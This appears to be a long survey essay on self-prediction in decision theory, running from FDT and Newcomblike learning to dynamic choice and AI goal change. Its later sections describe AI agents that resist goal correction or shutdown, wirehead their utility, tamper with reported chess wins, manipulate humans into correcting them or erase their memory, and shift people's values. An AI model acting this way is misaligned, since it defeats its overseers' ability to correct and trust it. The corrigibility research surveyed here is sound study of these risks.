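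Schwarz describes someone who could avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under FDT, this person should refuse if people who refuse are much less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz objects that this person has already received the threat and can no longer avoid it.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If followers of FDT chose not to have children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Under FDT he should therefore have children, and he ends up worse off than a man who follows CDT.

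Demski defends FDT by judging a policy according to the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. Always taking the right box costs $100, while always taking the left one does no harm unless the predictor makes a mistake. Taking the left box is therefore better on average unless the agent values avoiding the fire at more than $10²⁶. On this view, the person who sees the bomb had a good policy and was very unlucky.

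Another commenter in the same discussion points out that the example doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, the best policy is to take the left box when it looks empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb, so FDT doesn't recommend burning to death. The hard case is when the simulation also saw a bomb.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, also from 2026, keeps FDT's practical advice but describes it as a way of cooperating with one's past self. MacAskill would instead evaluate acts and characters separately, so defecting against a twin may be the best act even if the best kind of person to be is one who cooperates. Schwarz suggests that an engineer could also build a CDT agent that cares about others, or one too proud to give in to blackmail. Such an agent would gain many of the practical benefits of FDT.

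Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that FDT agents end up with more utility, at least in problems that reward agents only for their behavior, not the theory behind it. MacAskill objects that they never define this class of fair problems precisely. Schwarz adds that the result depends on when the comparison starts. Someone who already faces a blackmailer does better with CDT, while someone who hasn't yet attracted one may do better with FDT.

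Sjölander makes a similar complaint about the whole field and proposes judging a theory by the average utility in a population where everyone has to follow it. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure tells each agent to choose the act from which it estimates it would personally get the most.

### Is a forecast the same function as the later choice?

For a self-prediction term, the predictor is part of the agent. If the agent makes its forecast by running its decision function on exactly the inputs it will have when it chooses, the forecast and the choice can't differ, and functional decision theory removes the circle. A practical forecast would probably be cruder, and might come from a separate program that has learned from the agent's past behavior.

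In a simple model, a share k of the forecast follows the agent's actual choice, and the rest reflects an old habit of taking B (or both boxes). The predicted probability of A (or one box) is then k if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise. The table shows what the agent gets from each option.

| Share that follows the choice (k) | Contrarian: A or B | Conforming: A or B | Newcomb: one box or both |
|---|---|---|---|
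| 1 | 0 or 0 | 2 or 1 | 10 or 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 or 0 | 1.5 or 1 | 7.5 or 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 or 0 | 0.5 or 1 | 2.5 or 5 |
| 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 5 |

With the contrarian objective, a cruder forecast helps the agent, because the agent can then do something it didn't predict. With the other two objectives, FDT gives the better result only when k is above 1/2. Below that, an agent with the conforming objective keeps taking whichever action it habitually takes, A or B. Either forecast would come true, so the agent again has more than one consistent self-prediction and may be stuck with the worse one.

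Forecasts can also fail because the later self knows more. When an FDT agent observes something new, it changes which variable it sets, from FDT(P, G, x) to FDT(P, G, y), rather than simply updating its probabilities. A forecaster that considered y in advance can still predict the choice exactly.

For example, suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one if she predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. An FDT agent that sees the million in the second box still leaves the $1,000 in the first. It values this policy at $990,010 and a policy of taking both at $11,000, assuming it would take both boxes if the second were empty.

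Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a person who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping each gym visit at $1,000. If next week's choice is the same as today's in every relevant way, an FDT agent expects to go next week only if it goes today, so it goes. The argument is weaker if the agent may learn something by next week that its forecast didn't allow for, because the two choices then have different inputs. Determining how much weaker requires a theory of similar functions, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges nobody has yet worked out.

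In the earlier shutdown example, this dependence would remove the agent's reason to shut down. Shutting down is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0, and both choices also receive a correction of 10 − p, where p is the predicted probability of shutting down. If that prediction comes from the agent's own decision function, an FDT agent treats p as changing with its choice. Shutting down then gives 1 + 10 − 1 = 10, and refusing gives the same total, 0 + 10 − 0 = 10. The designers could restore the agent's reason to shut down by fixing p at 1 in advance, so that shutting down would still give 10 but refusing would give only 9.

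## Do learning agents settle on a consistent self-prediction?

FDT assumes that the agent already knows how predictions depend on its choice. An AI that learns from rewards usually starts without this knowledge. It tries actions, tracks the rewards they produce, and gradually favors the better ones. If the rewards also depend on a prediction of its behavior, every change in its behavior changes the rewards it is trying to learn, so it may settle on a poor policy or never settle on one.

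### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues study this problem in what they call Newcomblike decision processes, where the reward and the next situation can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. The three small objectives fit this description if p always equals the agent's current probability of taking A (or one box). Any other objective with a self-prediction term also fits if the agent predicts itself accurately throughout learning.

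The agents in this work keep an estimate of each action's Q-value. After each reward, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way toward the result. If the estimate was 4, the reward is 10 and the agent moves a tenth of the way, the new estimate is 4.6. There are two common rules for choosing actions from these estimates:

- An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries another one.
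- A softmax agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where β is called the temperature. If one action's estimate is higher by 1, that action is 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1.

Both ε and β normally shrink over time, so the agent explores less as it learns.

### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

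The central theorem makes two assumptions about the agent:

1. In the long run, it almost always takes an action whose estimate is at or very near the top.
2. If its policy settles, its estimates become accurate for that policy.

Any policy the agent settles on must then be ratifiable. Suppose it settled on a policy that sometimes takes A, although B earns more under that policy. It would eventually estimate that B is better and almost stop taking A, so it would not have settled on that policy. Q-learning and similar methods satisfy the second assumption if rewards vary continuously with the policy, the agent keeps trying every action, and it adjusts its estimates at suitable rates.

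In the Newcomb objective, an agent that always takes one box gets 10. But a learning agent occasionally explores by taking both, and the predictor responds only to its policy, not to individual exploratory choices. So when the agent explores, the opaque box is still full and it gets 15. It learns to take both boxes more often, so the predictor fills the opaque box less often, and the agent ends up with 5.

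An agent that stops exploring has accurate estimates only for the actions it still takes. For such an agent, Bell and colleagues prove only that those actions must all earn the same reward. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, so an agent that gave up on taking both boxes early could keep taking one box and getting 10. Its success would be luck, because giving up on actions early could also leave it stuck with a bad action in an ordinary problem.

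Sometimes the best policy fails even the weaker test. Suppose B pays −100(p − 1/2)², where p is the agent's probability of taking A, and A always pays 1 more than B. The best policy is to take A with probability 0.505, which earns about 0.5. But a learner that keeps exploring finds that A is better than B at every p. If it settles, it always takes A and earns −24.

### Agents that can't hold a mixture

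Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and the next situation vary continuously with the policy. The agent may still be unable to reach it. Under the contrarian objective, the only solution is p = 1/2, but an ε-greedy agent with a small ε always strongly favors one action. It favors A until its estimate for A falls below its estimate for B, then favors B until the reverse happens, and so on. It may take each action half the time over a long period, but the prediction follows its current policy, so the agent earns close to 0 instead of 1/2.

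A softmax agent can hold a mixture by keeping its estimates slightly apart. Bell and colleagues tested this with an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which the man gets 10 if he avoids Death, 0 if they meet in Damascus and 5 if they meet in Aleppo. If he goes to Aleppo with probability a, then

Aleppo is worth 10 − 5a, and Damascus is worth 10a.

These are equal at a = 2/3, where both are worth about 6.7. Going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time and Damascus one-third is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one.

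In the simulations, the temperature after n rounds was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. After 5,000 rounds, the temperature was about 0.08 for α = 0.3 and about 0.014 for α = 0.5. The researchers ran 20,000 simulations at each of a range of α values, and 510,000 at each of several closely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as a success if the agent's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. An agent that always went to Aleppo would have an estimate of about 5.

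The agents reliably found the solution if they cooled slowly enough. The success rate also had a kink at α = 0.5 that persisted when the researchers repeated the experiment. Fast cooling is risky because a few unlucky rewards can end exploration. At a temperature of 0.014, an estimate that is too low by 0.2 makes the agent more than a million times less likely to choose a city than an equally good one, so it hardly ever returns to correct the estimate.

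### Cycles and a solution that repels

Slow cooling doesn't always help. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent picks each move with the same probabilities as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns an average of −3, the lowest of any policy. Always playing rock would earn 0, because the opponent would always play rock too, but it isn't ratifiable because playing paper would do better against that opponent.

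Softmax agents don't seem to settle even on this bad solution. If the agent plays rock with probability 0.34 and the other two moves with probability 0.33 each, paper is worth −2.96, rock −2.97 and scissors −3.07. The agent therefore shifts toward paper, which makes scissors attractive. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax agents never converge in this game. They have no proof, but five simulated runs support the conjecture. In another five runs, ε-greedy agents kept switching among the three moves. Each cycle took longer than the last because the agents' estimates were averages over all past rounds, so new results took longer to outweigh old ones.

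They do have a proof for a different game, the Repellor Problem, which has three actions, A, B and C. If any action has a probability below 1/4, the reward for A is the probability of B, the reward for B is the probability of C, and the reward for C is the probability of A. An agent that mostly takes A would do better with C, one that mostly takes C would do better with B, and one that mostly takes B would do better with A. If all three probabilities are above 1/4, each action also earns a bonus that increases with its own probability.

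The only solution is to take each action a third of the time, which makes each worth about 2.03. But if the probability of A rises to 0.34 and the others fall to 0.33, A is worth 2.05, B 2.00 and C 2.01. The agent then takes A even more often and moves further from the solution. The mixed solution of the conforming objective repels an agent in the same way, but there the agent can settle on always taking A or always taking B, while the Repellor Problem has no other solution. The theorem covers agents that never stop exploring, update all their estimates at the same rate and become ever more sensitive to small differences, as softmax agents with falling temperatures can. With probability 1, their policies never converge.

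An agent can keep changing its policy and still divide its time among the actions in stable proportions. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent is nearly deterministic at any given moment and the problem has a single situation, it must do equally well by always taking any one of the actions that keep a positive share of its time. In the asymmetric Damascus game, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always going to Damascus earns 0, so an ε-greedy agent can't keep giving both cities a substantial share of its time.

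The agent can go to Aleppo nearly all the time. Whenever it explores Damascus, Death is waiting in Aleppo and the agent gets 10. Once these visits have raised its estimate for Damascus above 5, it switches to Damascus, gets 0 a few times and goes back to Aleppo. It averages about 5, although the mixture would earn 6.7.

### Training an agent on its own predictions

In those experiments the dependence on the policy came from the environment. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) puts a self-prediction term into the training objective itself. The agent's score is its reward minus a penalty for acting differently from what a model of its own behavior predicts. The model is a neural network that predicts the agent's next action along with its observations and rewards. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their training goes through 30 rounds of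 two steps:

1. The agent uses the model to imagine the next 15 moves and estimate the Q-value of each action. It multiplies each action's predicted probability by e^(0.01Q), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
2. The agent plays 20,000 games with this new policy. The researchers then retrain the model from scratch on all the games so far.

If the model predicts a 50% chance of cooperating, and cooperating is worth 10 more than defecting, the new probability of cooperating is 52.5%. These small steps keep the agent's behavior close to its self-prediction. Training on older games also makes the self-prediction lag behind the agent's behavior, which helps keep the process stable.

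The first step leaves the self-prediction unchanged when every action with a positive predicted probability has the same Q-value. This is the weaker test that Bell and colleagues found for agents that stop exploring. An action with a predicted probability of 0 would stay at 0 however good it was, because 0 times anything is 0.

For some objectives, an agent can do its best only if it never settles. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes an agent that tries to be predictable to a forecaster that keeps learning but unpredictable to one that has stopped. If the agent's policy stops changing, its actions follow a fixed pattern, which even a forecaster that has stopped learning could predict.

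### Choosing a prediction instead of an action

Fixed-point decision theory, which Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others developed, has the agent choose a prediction and lets the action follow from it. The agent's beliefs take the form of a map, b. For any set of probabilities p, b(p) is what the agent thinks the true probabilities would be if it believed p. For tomorrow's weather, b gives the same answer whatever p is. For a leap that requires confidence, the answer depends on p. The agent follows two rules:

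1. It must hold a p for which b(p) = p.
2. Among these, it picks the p with the highest expected utility.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the agent can satisfy the first rule. The second rule works like preferred personal equilibrium, except that the agent's body could carry out its predictions directly, whereas a shopper with a plan still compares buying with not buying when she reaches the shop. A robot that gives a 70% probability to raising its arm would then raise it 70% of the time. Every prediction about its own actions would come true, so it could choose whichever policy earns the most. For the Newcomb objective, it predicts that it will take one box, does so and gets 10.

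The theory doesn't need a separate list of actions, because an action is any part of the world that responds to the agent's predictions. But the agent then has to learn which parts respond, and how.

### Attracting and repelling solutions

Suppose a robot predicts that its motor will run with probability x, and the motor's actual probability of running depends on x. With amplifying wiring, the actual probability is 3x² − 2x³, which is generally further from 1/2 than x is. With damping wiring, it is 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³, which is generally closer to 1/2 than x is.

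| Robot's prediction | Amplifying wiring | Damping wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.97 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The consistent predictions are 0, 1/2 and 1 with either wiring. The wirings differ in what the robot can learn, because it observes only whether the motor runs, not the probability that it runs. The robot can compare how often the motor runs with what it predicted, and give more weight to hypotheses that favored a correction in the right direction.

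With amplifying wiring, a robot that predicts a 90% chance of the motor running sees it run 97% of the time, so it raises its prediction toward 1. Predictions below 1/2 fall toward 0 in the same way, so 0 and 1 are stable and 1/2 is unstable.

With damping wiring, a robot that predicts 0.9 sees the motor run only 76% of the time. If it lowers its prediction to 0.76, the motor runs 57% of the time. Its prediction ends up near 1/2, and the motor runs at random. If the robot were completely certain that the motor would run, it would also be right, but the slightest doubt would move its prediction away from certainty. Demski concludes that an agent can probably learn attracting solutions but not repelling ones. This can be a problem because the attracting solutions may not be the good ones.

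### How a false belief can hide a good solution

An agent can fail to find even an attracting solution. Suppose the wiring is amplifying and the robot wants the motor to run. The robot is considering two hypotheses, the true one and a false one in which the motor runs half as often as the robot predicts. Its map b is the weighted average of the two.

If the false hypothesis has a weight of 0.1, one consistent prediction is about 0.94. The robot chooses it, and the motor runs about 99% of the time. This is much closer to what the true hypothesis predicts, so the true hypothesis gains weight and the robot's prediction moves toward 1.

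If the false hypothesis has a weight above 0.2, the only consistent prediction is 0. The robot has to predict that the motor won't run, and the motor doesn't run. Both hypotheses predict this, so neither gains weight, and the robot never discovers that it could have turned the motor on.

One objection is that any agent can miss the benefits of something it never tries. Demski agrees that the robot's case is similar, but an ordinary learner can test an action that it expects to be bad. To test whether the motor would run, this robot would have to hold a prediction that it believes to be false, which the theory forbids.

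Another critic of the theory sees nothing wrong with using only attracting solutions. Suppose a robot observes two switches, one that it controls and one that flips at random, but doesn't know which is which. If the switch it controls amplifies its predictions, the robot can predict that both switches will mostly point up. The switch it controls then mostly points up, while the random one points up half the time, so the robot learns which one it controls. If the switch damps its predictions instead, the only consistent prediction is an even chance, so the robot can't choose between predictions. On this view, the robot's designer should make its motors amplify its predictions.

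### Biasing predictions toward success

Active inference, a theory of how brains work, also treats actions as the result of predictions, but biases the predictions toward success. This bias could make learning converge to good solutions from nearby.

One option is to put the bias in the motors, so that they shift the robot's predicted actions toward better ones. The motors would then need information about which actions are better. With a strong enough bias, the robot would take the best action given its beliefs, as in ordinary decision theory.

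The other option is to bias the predictions. For example, a news network might forecast bank runs, knowing that its forecasts help cause them. If each week brings about 5% more runs than it forecast, its honest forecasts will keep rising. The editors could cut every forecast by 10% to stop the rise, but the forecasts would no longer be honest, and viewers who found out would add the 10% back. Such bias would also undermine the shutdown corrections, which make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button only if its self-prediction is accurate.

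### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a learner that never has to estimate what an untaken action would have earned. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. The learner has to meet two requirements:

1. In the long run, its own estimates must not exceed what it earns on average.
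2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner's own estimate, the learner must keep testing it by following its advice. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

The learner can meet both requirements by holding an auction among its hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder determines what the learner does, pays its bid and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns.

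In the Newcomb objective, a hypothesis that promises 15 for taking both boxes can win at first. It pays 15, receives 5 and soon runs out of money. A hypothesis that promises 10 for taking one box then wins, pays 10 and receives 10, so it can continue indefinitely. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so the one that favors both boxes gets another chance from time to time, but these chances become rarer. The learner ends up taking one box almost always. (The theory itself uses rewards between 0 and 1, which changes only the scale.)

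Q-learning ends up taking both boxes because its predictor can't predict exploration, so an unexpected choice of both boxes earns 15. The predictor here predicts every choice, including the tests, so taking both boxes never earns more than 5. With such a predictor, the learner also gets an average of 2 from the conforming objective, because A yields 2 whenever the learner takes it. If the prediction came from the agent's past behavior instead, a single test of A after a long run of B would earn almost nothing, and the agent could keep choosing B.

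These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the learner needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. The guarantees also don't determine what happens when two such learners play against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the pair can end up close to any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, these outcomes include mutual cooperation.

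### Scoring whole policies

A learner could also estimate what each policy earns rather than what each action earns. In the Newcomb objective, it would then discover that always taking one box earns the most. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but aren't sure how practical it is. An agent with two actions in each of 20 situations has more than a million deterministic policies, and it would have to follow each one long enough for the predictor to recognize that policy.

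*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scores policies in this way. The agent can consider several models of the world without assigning them probabilities, and it picks the policy with the best result under the least favorable model. In one test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. Taking only the opaque box is the best policy if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested. It also found the best policy in the asymmetric Damascus game.

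In the Newcomb test, however, the researchers gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They tested learning separately, on a problem where the rewards didn't depend on the policy. The agent chose between two options, and in risky worlds the one that usually gave more reward could also cause a catastrophic loss. When nearly all worlds were risky, the agent had a catastrophe in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for a conventional learner that wrongly assumed nearly all were safe. When nearly all worlds were safe, the agent typically lost 39.6 units of reward by being cautious, compared with 0.4 for a conventional learner that correctly expected safety.

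## What does an agent do when it predicts that its goals will change?

The learning agents above change their behavior while their objective stays the same. An agent may also expect its objective to change, because its tastes drift or because someone plans to rewrite its program. It then has to predict what it will want as well as what it will do. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* traces the study of this problem to a 1956 paper by the economist Robert Strotz. Strotz described a consumer who makes the best possible spending plan and later abandons it, even though nothing unexpected happens.

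### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Lotito illustrates the problem with an example that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976. A person is considering an addictive drug. She would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms her, but once she has started, she will prefer to continue. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Value to her now | Value to her once addicted |
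|---|---|---|
| Never start | 6 | no longer possible |
| Start, then stop | 10 | 3 |
| Start and continue | 0 | 8 |

What she does depends on how she treats her later preferences:

- A naive agent ignores the coming change. She starts the drug, planning to stop, but then compares 8 with 3 and continues. By her original standard, she ends up with 0.
- A sophisticated agent predicts that she would continue, so she doesn't count stopping as a real possibility. She compares 6 with 0 and never starts.
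- A resolute agent starts, and then stops as planned even though she would now rather continue. By her original standard, she gets 10.

In sophisticated choice, an agent reasons by backward induction, using her later preferences to predict her last choice and her present preferences to make the first one. The prediction isn't circular, because what she will want once addicted doesn't depend on what she predicted.

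A sophisticated agent will also sacrifice something to control her later self. If a clinic could guarantee that she would stop in time, she would give up as much as 4 for its help, the difference between 10 and 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the classic example of Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. He predicts that their song will make him want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast.

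An agent's preferences can change predictably just because a reward gets closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people who plan to save for retirement but prefer to spend the money whenever the time to save arrives. Suppose a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days she has to wait for it. If she can have a reward of 6 in five days or a reward of 10 in eight days, she values them at 1 and 1.11, so she plans to wait for the larger one. When the smaller reward arrives, she values it at 6 and the larger one at only 2.5, so she takes the smaller one. An agent with a fixed daily discount factor γ never reverses its preference, because it compares 6 with 10γ³ on both days.

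Few people seem to plan around such changes. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

### Is it rational to be resolute?

The resolute agent does best in the drug example, but only by the standard she held at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent can choose against her own preferences. If she stops because she cares about keeping to her plans, that concern should be part of the value she assigns to stopping, and she would then be following her preferences.

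*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) considers a case that is more favorable to resolute choice. At the start of her coffee break, a person would rather watch one episode of a TV show than none, and would rather watch none than two. After the first episode, she will prefer two to one. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she would watch a second episode, so she watches none, even though she would prefer one episode to none both at the start of the break and after the first episode.

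The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a resolution if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. Stopping after one episode passes this test, even while she is tempted to continue. The 2017 paper objects that there is no fixed standard for deciding which resolution is best, because her preferences change. After the first episode, she would prefer to have resolved to watch two. Gauthier's test is easier to justify when two farmers promise to help with each other's harvest, because what each farmer wants doesn't change.

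### Three ways to judge a new goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study AIs that can rewrite their own policy or utility function at any step and know what each rewrite would do. Such an agent values an action a after a history h as

Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′)],

where h′ is the history one step later, u is a utility function and V is the value of everything after that. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three agents by how they fill in this formula:

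- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will continue, even after a rewrite.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what it would really do after the rewrite.

An example from the philosopher Simon Goldstein shows the difference. An AI has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 to it, and has time to make 500 more. It could instead switch to a goal that values only staples, at 10 each, and would then make 500 staples.

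| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1,000 | 5,000 | switches |
| Ignorant | 1,000 | 1,000 | either |
| Realistic | 1,000 | 500 | refuses |

The hedonistic agent has even better options than staples. Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it change its utility function to give the maximum of 1 whatever happens. They prove that making this change at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because it then expects a total utility of 1/(1 − γ), the most any plan can give (10 if γ is 0.9). After the change, the agent no longer cares about winning at chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

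The ignorant agent provably assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification, so it has no reason to avoid a change that damages it. Designers can easily build such an agent by accident if they assume that its actions affect only the world outside it.

### The theorem about realistic agents

The third theorem says that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every action it goes on to take will also be optimal by its original utility function, however it has rewritten itself in the meantime. The proof takes one step at a time:

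1. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act worse, by the original utility function, after some observation.
2. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so this flaw lowers the expected value of adopting the policy.
3. The agent could take the same outward action now and keep its original policy, which doesn't have the flaw. That option is strictly better.
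4. The agent therefore doesn't adopt the flawed policy, and the same argument applies at the next step.

This supports the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals. But it adds the conditions that the agent predicts the effects of self-modification and judges them by its present goal.

The theorem allows harmless changes, such as faster code that makes the same choices. It also allows the agent to adopt a policy that would act badly in situations the agent will never reach. It doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, because this changes what the player observes, not its utility function.

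Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's self-modifications don't affect its observations. This rules out cases like Holtman's simulation, in which a visitor offered the agent extra cars for deleting part of its reward function.

### Why accurate self-prediction leads to resistance

The ignorant and realistic agents have the same goal and the same beliefs about the outside world. They differ only in what they predict about their own behavior. The ignorant agent expects to keep making paperclips after the switch, as a naive agent expects to stop taking the drug. The realistic agent knows it would make staples, so it refuses the new goal, as a sophisticated agent refuses the first dose.

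In Goldstein's example, the realistic agent would sacrifice up to 500 paperclips to keep its designers from changing its goal, while the ignorant agent would sacrifice none. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function. It may also remove useful parts of its design. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it will have an incentive to stop learning. If it sometimes explores at random, it may stop, because exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

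A resolute agent might not resist a change of goal from making paperclips to making staples, since it could accept the new goal and carry on making paperclips. But the designers would still not have corrected its behavior.

Making an agent worse at predicting itself isn't a good solution, because an agent that doesn't foresee changes to its goals accepts harmful changes as readily as corrections. Utility indifference instead lets the agent predict accurately and compensates it for the utility it would lose by being corrected.

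### Learning to predict one's own valuations

Real agents won't know exactly what each self-modification would do. A program can't work out in time what it would decide with ten times its computing power, for example. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, therefore describes an agent that learns to predict its own valuations:

1. For each past step, the agent calculates how much utility followed, counting later utility for less.
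2. It adds these values to its record of observations.
3. It looks for the program that best explains the whole record, favoring shorter programs. This program has to predict the values as well as the observations.
4. It uses the program to predict the value of each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest predicted value.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the utilities recorded from some step onward are 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The discounted sum is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75. Dividing by 1 − 0.5³ adjusts for the short record and gives about 0.86, out of a maximum of 2.

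The agent plans only its next action and assumes nothing about what it will later become. If higher values followed earlier increases in its computing power, it can predict that another increase will help. Hibbard compares this to estimating how well an improved chess program will play before anyone builds it, using the known relation between search depth and playing strength.

Hibbard sees no circularity here, because an agent with limited history and resources learns only an approximate model of itself. The agent always has a prediction to act on, since it fits the model to the past. But the values it tries to predict still depend on its later choices, and those depend on its later predictions. Like the learning agents in the Repellor Problem, it might keep changing its behavior without settling, and Hibbard doesn't prove that it will settle.

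Hibbard wants the agent's utility to come from a model of people's values, which also change. The agent could use people's values at the time of each action. It would then keep up with changes in them, but it could also gain by making people easier to please. Alternatively, the agent could judge all its actions by people's values on a single date, with a built-in rule that moves the date forward from time to time. It would then have no reason to change people, but it might delete the rule because new values would interfere with its current goals, which is also why the realistic agent resists correction.

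Hibbard proposes evaluating each action by the values people hold just before it, but giving the action a value of 0 if it makes people rate the same events more highly. For instance, if people would have rated the results at 0.4 before the action but rate them at 0.7 afterward, the action gets 0. One version requires only that ratings not rise on average. The strictest allows no increase at any later time, which would also discourage teaching people to appreciate something they already have. Hibbard doesn't expect a proof that the agent will avoid manipulating people in new situations, but thinks it may be possible to estimate how likely manipulation is.

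### Can one utility function make an agent accept correction?

A realistic agent resists correction because its present goal favors other outcomes. Designers might therefore look for a goal that favors accepting correction. TurnTrout, in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, tests this idea in a very small world. (TurnTrout is the pen name of the AI researcher Alex Turner. VNM refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent with consistent preferences among gambles acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of one utility function.)

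The world has three places, A, B and C, and the agent's reward depends only on the state of the world after ten steps. If the agent disables the humans' ability to correct it at the first step, it can then go to any of the three places. Otherwise, the humans give it a new policy that takes it to a place they choose, such as A. The agent knows this, so it predicts its own behavior accurately.

If the reward depends only on the place, the agent never has a positive reason to accept correction, because it could disable correction and go to A anyway. It is willing to accept correction only if no other place has a higher reward than A. It is willing whichever place the humans choose only if all three places have the same reward, in which case it has no goal.

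The reward could also depend on whether the humans have corrected the agent. If every corrected ending has a higher reward than every uncorrected one, the agent accepts correction to any of the three places. But it still prefers to be corrected when the humans would otherwise leave it alone, so it manipulates them into correcting it, just as the earlier agent alarmed its programmers because it valued shutting down too highly.

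Few reward functions favor correction. If an agent can go to three places, A, B and C, and humans would send it to A, it can end up at A with correction, or at A, B or C without it. If these four outcomes all have different rewards, the corrected one has the highest reward in only one in four of the ways to assign them. With 99 places instead of three, it would be one in 100.

TurnTrout proved the result only for this small world, but a commenter described a more general argument. In the commenter's example, a robot in a hallway should go right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If people flip the switch back and forth, the robot passes the same spot several times. A robot that always moved toward positions of higher utility could never return to a spot it had left. The designers could include the switch in the utility function, but the robot might then have a reason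 to control the switch. Another commenter noted that the argument still allows an agent to rewrite its utility function after every correction.

An agent whose goals change can sometimes still act as if it had a single utility function. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions under which a naive and a sophisticated consumer would make the same plan, and one unchanging utility function would explain that plan. The drug example doesn't meet these conditions, because the naive agent starts taking the drug and the sophisticated one doesn't.

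Another commenter objected that TurnTrout's proof fails if the reward can depend on everything the agent does and not just on the final state, because the designers could then penalize disabling correction. TurnTrout thinks this bans one bad action without addressing the general problem. A correction payment like Holtman's would also work in the small world, but the agent would be indifferent to whether it was corrected, so manipulation could still be among its best options. For example, if the humans were going to correct it at the second step, it could manipulate them into doing so at the first and erase their memory of it. The final result would be the same, so a reward based only on results would give the agent no reason to be honest.

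TurnTrout prefers to penalize the agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals, relative to doing nothing. If the humans would correct an agent that did nothing, disabling correction greatly changes what the agent could achieve, so the penalty is large. The penalty also discourages the agent from seeking a correction that the humans don't plan to make. TurnTrout doesn't consider this a full solution.

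One commenter suggested rewarding the agent for being in a state from which it would respond properly to any signal the humans might send. The commenter then realized that this reward would depend on the agent's policy. To calculate it, the agent would have to predict its own responses, so the reward would contain a self-prediction term.

### Averaging present and future goals

Goldstein's own proposal is to change how the agent weighs its goals. It adapts a theory from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, about choices that change what a person values. The agent evaluates each outcome by

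w × (present utility) + (1 − w) × (future utility),

where w is the weight on its present goal. If w is 1, the agent is realistic, and if w is 0, it is hedonistic. With equal weights, switching to staples is worth (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750 and keeping the paperclip goal is worth 1,000, so the agent accepts the change.

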